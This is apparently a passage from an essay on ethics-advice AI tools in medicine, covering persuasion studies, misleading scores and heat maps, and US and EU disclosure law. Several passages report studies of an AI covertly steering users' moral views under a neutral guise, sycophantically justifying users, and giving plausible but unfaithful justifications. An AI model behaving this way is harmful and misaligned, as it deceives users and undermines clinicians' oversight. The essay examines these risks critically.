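Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite result from a laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank. About 40 people in each of three groups answered 18 dilemmas aloud after hearing other answers. One group heard answers from six actors posing as participants. The other two heard answers from a supposed AI, which was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. One of these two groups heard only the AI's choices, and the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what most people consider right. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI was more influential with reasons than without, and about as influential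 as the actors.

The study's measure makes it hard to tell whether giving reasons increased conformity. The study defines conformity as the share of answers that match the source's, but its main test uses the average distance from "predicted" answers and treats a smaller distance as more conformity. That distance was 1.23 with reasons and 1.56 without. The predicted answers came from a control group that heard no advice, and the researchers had chosen the AI's answers to contradict that group. On a literal reading, then, a smaller distance would mean that people conformed less.

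The interviews fit their interpretation better. Some people who had heard only the AI's choices dismissed it as a "soulless machine" or assumed that its training was unfinished. Some who had heard reasons credited it with ethical knowledge.

If both results are correct, the dilemmas may explain the difference. Either answer to the bridge dilemma is defensible, so people may accept advice given without reasons. The supposed AI in Moscow kept giving answers that seemed wrong, and without reasons people could assume it was faulty. Reasons might then influence people most when the advice looks wrong, which is when they have most cause for suspicion. An experiment could test this by varying both the reasons and how odd the advice is.

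An empty reason can sometimes persuade people almost as well as a real one. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. For 20 pages, 24% agreed with either the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

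Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with a program that recommends meals. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but the study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

An ethics tool's equivalent would be "The tool advises against transfusion because this option performed better in its ethical assessment." A doctor deciding whether to override a refusal would probably want more explanation than that, as people did when the favour was large, but a doctor clicking through the tenth routine alert of a shift might not.

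### Reasons that sound good

In several studies, people have rated moral arguments by AI as highly as arguments by humans, or higher. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate pairs of moral evaluations, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, without revealing the source. According to The Psychologist, participants tended to find GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. The human answers came from university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference in ratings to style.

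In 2025, Dillion and colleagues used a tougher comparison, the Ethicist column in the New York Times, which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that participants in that study rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than both ordinary people's advice and Appiah's.

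Meincke and colleagues tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas that Appiah's column published after GPT-4's release. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% interval from 0.26 lower to 0.48 higher. When people had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison.

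In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of advice affects which advice people prefer. Before seeing any advice, participants preferred a human expert to GPT-4 in 72.6% of cases. Another group read both pieces of advice with labels and preferred the human's in 53.2% of cases. Without labels, the human's share was 46.3%. The drop from 72.6% is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from who should give the advice to which text was more useful. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner, and labelling lowered GPT-4's share by about seven points.

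These ratings measure plausibility. They do not show whether GPT-4's stated reasons influenced its conclusions, and raters could not have determined this from the text.

Cues other than wording can also affect how people receive advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent the agent seems, and that features such as its voice can convey intelligence.

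*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied an adviser's verdict and its reasons separately. 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One matched the participant's values in both its verdict and its reasons, one matched only in its verdict, and one only in its reasons.

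When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often (40% of the time) chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite of what their values favoured. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the adviser that shared only their verdict, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. This preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when asked whom to consult, and 38% of the time when asked whom they would let act on their behalf.

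Choosing whom to ask for advice is different from following it, and it can be sensible to seek a different opinion from someone with similar values. But a doctor could be drawn to an ethics tool because its reasons fit her values, even when its verdict doesn't appeal to her.

To prepare the replies, Park and colleagues had a language model argue for each option from each of the two competing values, which produced four replies per dilemma. One reply about the promotion might recommend family time because being there matters, and another might recommend it because turning the job down leaves room for a better offer later. Human readers had to recognise the intended option and value at least 85% of the time. Since a model can argue clearly for either option from either value, a doctor who finds her own values in a justification has learned little about whether the verdict depended on them.

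*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot with a hidden aim. Users rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with the chatbot. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach, but also told it to influence the rating without revealing the direction. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to emphasise considerations such as irreversible harm; if it was above 5, mitigating factors such as pressure on the person involved.

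Two users could therefore hear opposite considerations about the same event because their first ratings differed. Even if every consideration were true and relevant, the display would be unfaithful because it hid why they were chosen. According to the paper's title, brief conversations lastingly changed people's moral values.

Warnings may not offer much protection. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to treat the user's conduct in a personal conflict as justified. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

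### What a number seems to mean

A doctor can misread a score even if the program calculated it correctly. Suppose METHAD, the prototype that rates treatments from 0 to 1, gives a treatment 0.7. She might mistake this for a 70% probability that the treatment is right. A probability concerns something that can turn out true or false, and no later event can show whether the treatment was right. The mistake could affect her decision if she multiplied the score by a real probability, such as a surgeon's estimate of a 70% chance of survival. The result, 0.49, would be meaningless, but it would look like a reason not to operate.

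She might also read the score as a measure of certainty, like the confidence figures Mitsuyama and colleagues collected from language models. She would then dismiss the tool's strongest objections, which score near 0, as its least reliable advice.

A real confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. The AI that Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* was 99.3% confident when it missed an abnormality on an X-ray, and it was wrong on nine of the study's 21 examinations. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that language models express high confidence whether or not their clinical answers are accurate. Researchers can check calibration in radiology against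 the correct diagnosis, but in ethics they can only check it against somebody's moral judgement.

A number can also look more exact than the information behind it. Rainey and colleagues' AI gave one of its wrong answers with 65.24% confidence, but the two decimal places mean nothing in a system that is wrong so often. In ethics tools, the inputs themselves are rough. When the woman refused the transfusion, invented tool A from the section on weighted scores gave it 0.65, which counts as approval. That score was based on a benefit rating of 0.9. If another doctor rated the benefit at 0.5, the score would be 0.45, and the tool would advise against the transfusion. Displaying "0.45 to 0.65, depending on the benefit" would be less impressive than "0.65", but it would show the doctor that her own estimate determines the tool's recommendation.

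A tool's overall accuracy figure can also mislead. METHAD agreed with the labels in 75% of test cases but did far worse on mental health, so the overall figure would give a doctor with a psychiatric patient far too much confidence in the tool. Its accuracy on similar cases is more relevant, but the test included only three mental health cases, so the display should also show the number of cases.

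These misreadings follow from what the scales mean. An experiment is needed to measure how often doctors would make them with a moral score and how much a better label would help.

### Biased models and heat maps

The most informative experiment on explanations for clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 American hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. They saw predictions from accurate AI models in some cases and from deliberately biased ones in others, such as a model that favoured pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, coloured overlays that highlight the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

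| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of those points. Even that recovery could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have restored most of the lost accuracy.

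This is discouraging because the heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas with little relevance to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong. Most of them did not benefit from it. Even when a display faithfully shows a bad basis for a decision, a busy reader may not recognise it as bad. A heat map over an X-ray is also an indirect way to reveal a bias about age. A written statement such as "The patient's age raised this prediction" would be much easier to question.

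Rainey and colleagues tested heat maps on 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images. Each participant examined up to three sets of arm and hand X-rays from an Australian hospital. They first judged each image unaided, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the AI's verdict with its percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

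| Average accuracy | Unaided | After heat map | After verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly in both groups after they saw the heat maps, though not by a statistically significant amount. It should have held steady or risen if the heat maps had helped people distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The clearest harm was in examinations that showed an abnormality, where accuracy averaged across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict.

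One possible reason is that the heat map came without the model's diagnosis. A bright patch on the wrist shows which area affected the model's output, but not whether it counted towards a fracture or healthy bone, so participants had to guess. Students reported changing their minds because of the heat map more often than radiographers did (23.5% against 14.3%).

The study can't fully separate the effects of the heat map and the verdict, because everyone saw both in the same order. Viewing conditions were also poor, since more than 40% of participants used a phone. Unaided accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so many participants couldn't reliably check the AI's work.

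Participants' reported trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, but its verdicts still influenced them. ChatGPT's advice likewise influenced people who did not regard it as a moral authority. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who express doubts about a tool won't be misled by its errors.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help users catch an error if it makes a claim they can check against the case. Otherwise, it may only persuade them to accept the advice. The same explanation can do either, depending on who reads it. If a tool highlights a crack in an image of a bone, a radiologist can look at the spot and check whether the bone is cracked, but a first-year student may have to take it on trust.

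Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They also conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Developers who want doctors to follow a tool may not see this as a problem. Hildt reports that Amann and colleagues suggested explanations could be an efficient way to increase dispatchers' trust in, and compliance with, the Copenhagen software that detected cardiac arrests. More compliance is good when an alert is right, but the software also raised many false alarms. If an explanation increased compliance with every alert, dispatchers would send more ambulances to people who didn't need them.

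The lines of the ethics checklist for the woman who refuses a transfusion also differ in how easily a doctor can check them:

| Checklist line | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|
| Patient can decide for herself: yes | Her capacity, by assessing her, though colleagues may disagree |
| Patient knows the likely consequences: yes | Her understanding, by asking her to explain them |
| Danger to anyone else: none | Whether anyone depends on her or she is pregnant |
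| Benefit to the patient: favours transfusion | The likely benefit, but not how much it should count |
| Respect for her autonomy: against transfusion | Nothing beyond the facts above; she can only agree or disagree |

The lines that state facts are the most useful for catching errors. In the Mount Sinai test, for example, a line stating what the parents had decided would have exposed the models' mistake. Showing the relevant sentence from the notes beside it would help more, because the doctor could compare the two without searching the record.

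The last two lines of the checklist are moral judgements. They can start a useful argument among colleagues, but a doctor might read them as findings, especially if they are formatted like the facts.

A rule trail can also make a disputed judgement look settled. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx, the rule-based adviser on treatment refusals, needs a definite answer to each training case and cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. A trail that reads "Full-autonomy clause: met" therefore does not show that another ethicist might have trained the program differently. The developers could ask several ethicists to answer the training cases, then display how many agreed.

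If the checklist leaves out something that mattered, such as the woman's age, the doctor could confirm every line and still miss it. To catch the omission, the doctor needs a way to change the case. The program could run the case again with a different age and display "Same patient aged 30: advice changes to transfusion". That line would show the result of an actual run, and most doctors would see at once that something was wrong. But someone has to choose which facts to vary, and doctors would soon stop reading a long list of such lines.

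None of the experiments above showed clinicians an ethics display that the researchers knew to be unfaithful. In one of the closest experiments, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with biased models, but the task was diagnosis and the heat maps gave some indication of the bias. Park and colleagues and the covertly persuasive chatbot study showed moral reasons written to order to people who were not clinicians, but did not test whether those readers could tell what had determined the reasons.

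Researchers could run such an experiment with a simple program that respects a refusal only if the patient is over 70. Suppose 300 doctors see its correct advice to respect the 71-year-old woman's refusal. One hundred see only the advice, 100 also see the false reason that a competent adult's refusal is binding, and 100 also see the true reason, her age. All 300 then predict what the program would advise for a 30-year-old who refuses. If 60 of the doctors who saw no reason expect it to respect the refusal, and 90 of those who saw the false reason do, then the false reason has misled about 30 doctors in every 100.

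The researchers could then show everyone the program's actual advice for the younger patient and count how many follow it. The transfusion case is probably too familiar for this step, so a less settled case would be more revealing, such as a patient with fluctuating capacity who refuses a feeding tube.

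## What regulators and courts require a tool to disclose

A law could require a tool's display to reflect the real basis of a decision, or only to be understandable. Most of the rules below mainly require an understandable account. Some of their wording implies that the account should also be true, but they contain little about how to check this. The clearest requirement for a true account comes from a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Legislators did not have ethics tools in mind, so it is often unclear which tools a rule covers.

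### The American exemption for reviewable advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support. According to the statute's official text on govinfo, exempt software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
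- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition is legal, but the FDA still regulates it as a device. The FDA can withdraw an exemption if it finds that using the software would probably have serious health consequences. In making that decision, it must consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

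The provision does not define "basis". On a natural reading, nobody can review the basis of a recommendation if the screen shows something else. But the condition concerns what the developer intends, and a developer might sincerely believe that a language model's justification shows how it reached its advice.

The FDA explains its reading of the statute in guidance that is not legally binding. The revision of 6 January 2026 replaced the 2022 version, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA reissued the revision on 29 January with a minor correction, and its page for the document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

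*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, describes what the FDA recommends for the fourth condition. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose and intended users, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other approaches if professionals can still independently review the basis for the output.

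One of the FDA's examples of failure is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling explains its purpose and intended patients, but a doctor cannot tell which information from the record the program considers or what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were. This phrase comes close to requiring faithfulness, since a variable that made no difference to a recommendation did not influence it.

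The FDA does not recommend any test of whether the variables a tool displays are the ones that influenced its recommendation. It asks for the results of validation studies, which show how well the recommendations perform, and notes that some developers may need usability testing, which shows whether professionals can use the information. A tool could do well in both even if its display were plausible but misrepresented the basis for its recommendations.

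### A score, a rule trail and a justification under the test

A tool meant for emergencies like the woman's heavy internal bleeding would not qualify for the exemption, whatever it displayed. The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. Suppose instead that she is due for an operation in six weeks and refuses blood in advance.

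A tool that advises "do not transfuse" might still fail the third condition, because the FDA distinguishes recommendations from a specific treatment directive. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate, but its guidance has no example like hers, where transfusion may be clinically appropriate and still wrong because she refuses it. A ranked list of options, such as operating without blood or postponing the operation, would be safer for the developer.

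A bare score of 0.27 would almost certainly fail the fourth condition, because it identifies neither the inputs nor the key variables. METHAD's developers could add the twenty answers from the form, a description of the network and each factor's contribution. They would also have to describe the training cases. The FDA wants doctors to be able to judge whether the data represent their patients, but with an ethics tool it matters just as much whose moral judgements the data contain. Some of METHAD's labels came from an ethics team in Munich, which a doctor in Texas might want to know.

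A rule trail fits the FDA's guidance best. The FDA cites matching a patient's data to criteria in practice guidelines as an example of how to show the logic behind a recommendation. MedEthEx's trail does something similar and accurately reflects its rule, but it would need more explanation because few doctors would know what "autonomy +3" means. A checklist could look equally compliant even if the values behind its items carried information about the patient's age.

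A language model's justification is the easiest display to make look compliant, because it is already in plain language and can mention facts about the patient and cite guidelines. If the patient's age changed the advice but the justification omits it, the justification conceals a key variable and the tool should not qualify for the exemption. But a developer could truthfully list "the patient's notes" as the input, and only a counterfactual test would reveal the omission. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether a tool qualifies, because exempt software does not need FDA clearance before sale.

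The test may not apply to general chatbots at all. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics' summary of a later FDA paper, explains that the agency regulates functions intended for medical use, not language models as such. A company that sells a chatbot for general use can argue that it never intended the chatbot to advise on treatment, even if doctors use it that way. A medical tool built for patients or relatives, however, could not use the exemption, which covers only advice to professionals.

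### Automation bias and the plans for generative AI

The FDA's guidance also discusses automation bias, which the agency expects to increase when a decision is urgent. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version adds that the agency will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the fourth condition.

Pathologists gave an AI's estimates somewhat more weight under time pressure, so the concern about time is reasonable. But doctors with enough time and a reviewable display may still miss errors. CORA's wrong answers swayed some physicians who could see its sources and had already recorded their own answers.

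In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments are open until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500. Formal guidance is likely to follow, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

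The paper suggests ten areas in which developers could test a device. According to Innolitics, one is calibration, where false confidence about contested information counts as a safety failure. Another is communication, which includes automation bias. A third is whether answers stay stable when testers repeat a question, paraphrase it or change the order of its parts. This test might have caught the reversal in the case of the nine-year-old girl's surgery. None of the ten covers whether the stated reasons match what produced the output. The FDA could add this without a new method, because the stability tests could also show whether the justification mentions the change that altered the advice.

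### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Three articles bear on displays:

| Article | Operative words | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Deployers, such as hospitals |
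| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the output and remain aware of "automation bias" | Staff who oversee the system |
| 86, individual explanations | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" | People affected by a decision |

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for people to use it well, which mainly means they must be able to understand it. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

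Article 14 offers a better argument for faithfulness because it requires that overseers can correctly interpret a tool's output. A doctor who believes that a tool advised against transfusion because the patient refused it, when the real factor was the patient's age, has misinterpreted the output. A regulator could therefore treat an unfaithful display as a failure of oversight, though the article does not say so outright. The article also requires that overseers can disregard or override the output. To counter automation bias, it relies on overseers being aware of the bias. Qazi and colleagues' first trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough.

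Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. A hospital might comply by explaining that the doctor consulted a tool and then decided on certain grounds. That explanation could be true even if the tool's display was false.

Under the Act, an ethics tool is high-risk in only two cases. The first is when the tool is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. METHAD might qualify because it rates treatments, but its makers could argue that it advises on ethics and has no medical purpose. The second is when the tool has a use listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients or public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare. Article 86 applies only to systems on this list. A patient could invoke it against a triage tool that gave her a low priority, but probably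 not against a tool that advised her doctor to override her refusal.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14.

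It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It belongs to a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. This suggests that the right to an explanation may already exist. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

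### "Actually applied": the ruling in C-203/22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how the Court came to interpret this right in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient, and she wanted to know why.

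The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog. The word "actually" makes this the strongest rule here, because a plausible account of how someone might have reached the same credit rating would not satisfy it. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so an accurate account that she could not understand would not be enough either.

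The Court did not require the company to hand over its algorithm, and considered that an algorithm alone would not be an intelligible explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual test. For an ethics tool, the explanation might read, "If you had been 30, the tool would have advised respecting your refusal." That sentence is easy to understand and can be checked by running the tool again.

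An explanation can still mislead by leaving out relevant factors. A company could report that a higher income would have changed a credit rating but omit that a different postcode would have too. The heading of the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) lists verification of the information's accuracy as an issue. Where a company claims trade secrets, Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points to confidential proceedings. A court or data protection authority can then examine the material and decide how much the person may see, so someone other than the company can check the explanation.

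METHAD and MedEthEx could meet this standard for the step from inputs to advice. A hospital using a language model would have more trouble. It could not safely forward the model's own justification without further tests of whether the reasons in it were "actually applied". It could give a partial but more reliable account by rerunning the case several times with different facts and reporting which ones changed the advice.

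Most ethics tools only advise a doctor, however, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court widened this in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. If courts extended this reasoning to hospitals, a patient's right to an explanation would depend on how closely doctors follow the tool, so evidence of automation bias would help the patient's case. But the explanation may take a month to arrive, so the right is more useful for challenging a decision afterwards than for preventing one.

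### What jurors make of an override

Liability rules affect displays less directly, by influencing whether doctors dare to disagree with a tool. In a 2026 mock-jury study with 282 participants, about 75% found that a radiologist using AI had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. If about half of the participants saw each version, the 22-point difference has a rough 95% interval of 11 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

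This suggests that evidence of a careful process gives clinicians some protection if their decision to override a tool turns out badly, although more than half of the mock jurors still found a breach after two readings. With an ethics tool, the nearest equivalent of a second reading would be to record a judgement before seeing the advice, then record the reasons for keeping or changing it. Doctors who know that this protection is limited might follow a tool against their own judgement, which would be hard to distinguish from automation bias in the hospital's records.

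Following an ethics tool can be just as risky. A doctor who transfuses a competent adult against her will may face a claim for treatment without consent, even if the tool recommended it and the patient recovered. We can infer little about how a jury would see that case from how mock jurors judged a missed finding on a scan.

A display could also become evidence. A lawyer might read the tool's persuasive justification to the jury and ask why the doctor rejected it. If the justification was unfaithful, the doctor's best reply would be to rerun the case with one fact changed and show that the advice had depended on something else, such as the patient's age. The doctor could do this only if the hospital had kept the exact input and could still run the same version of the model.
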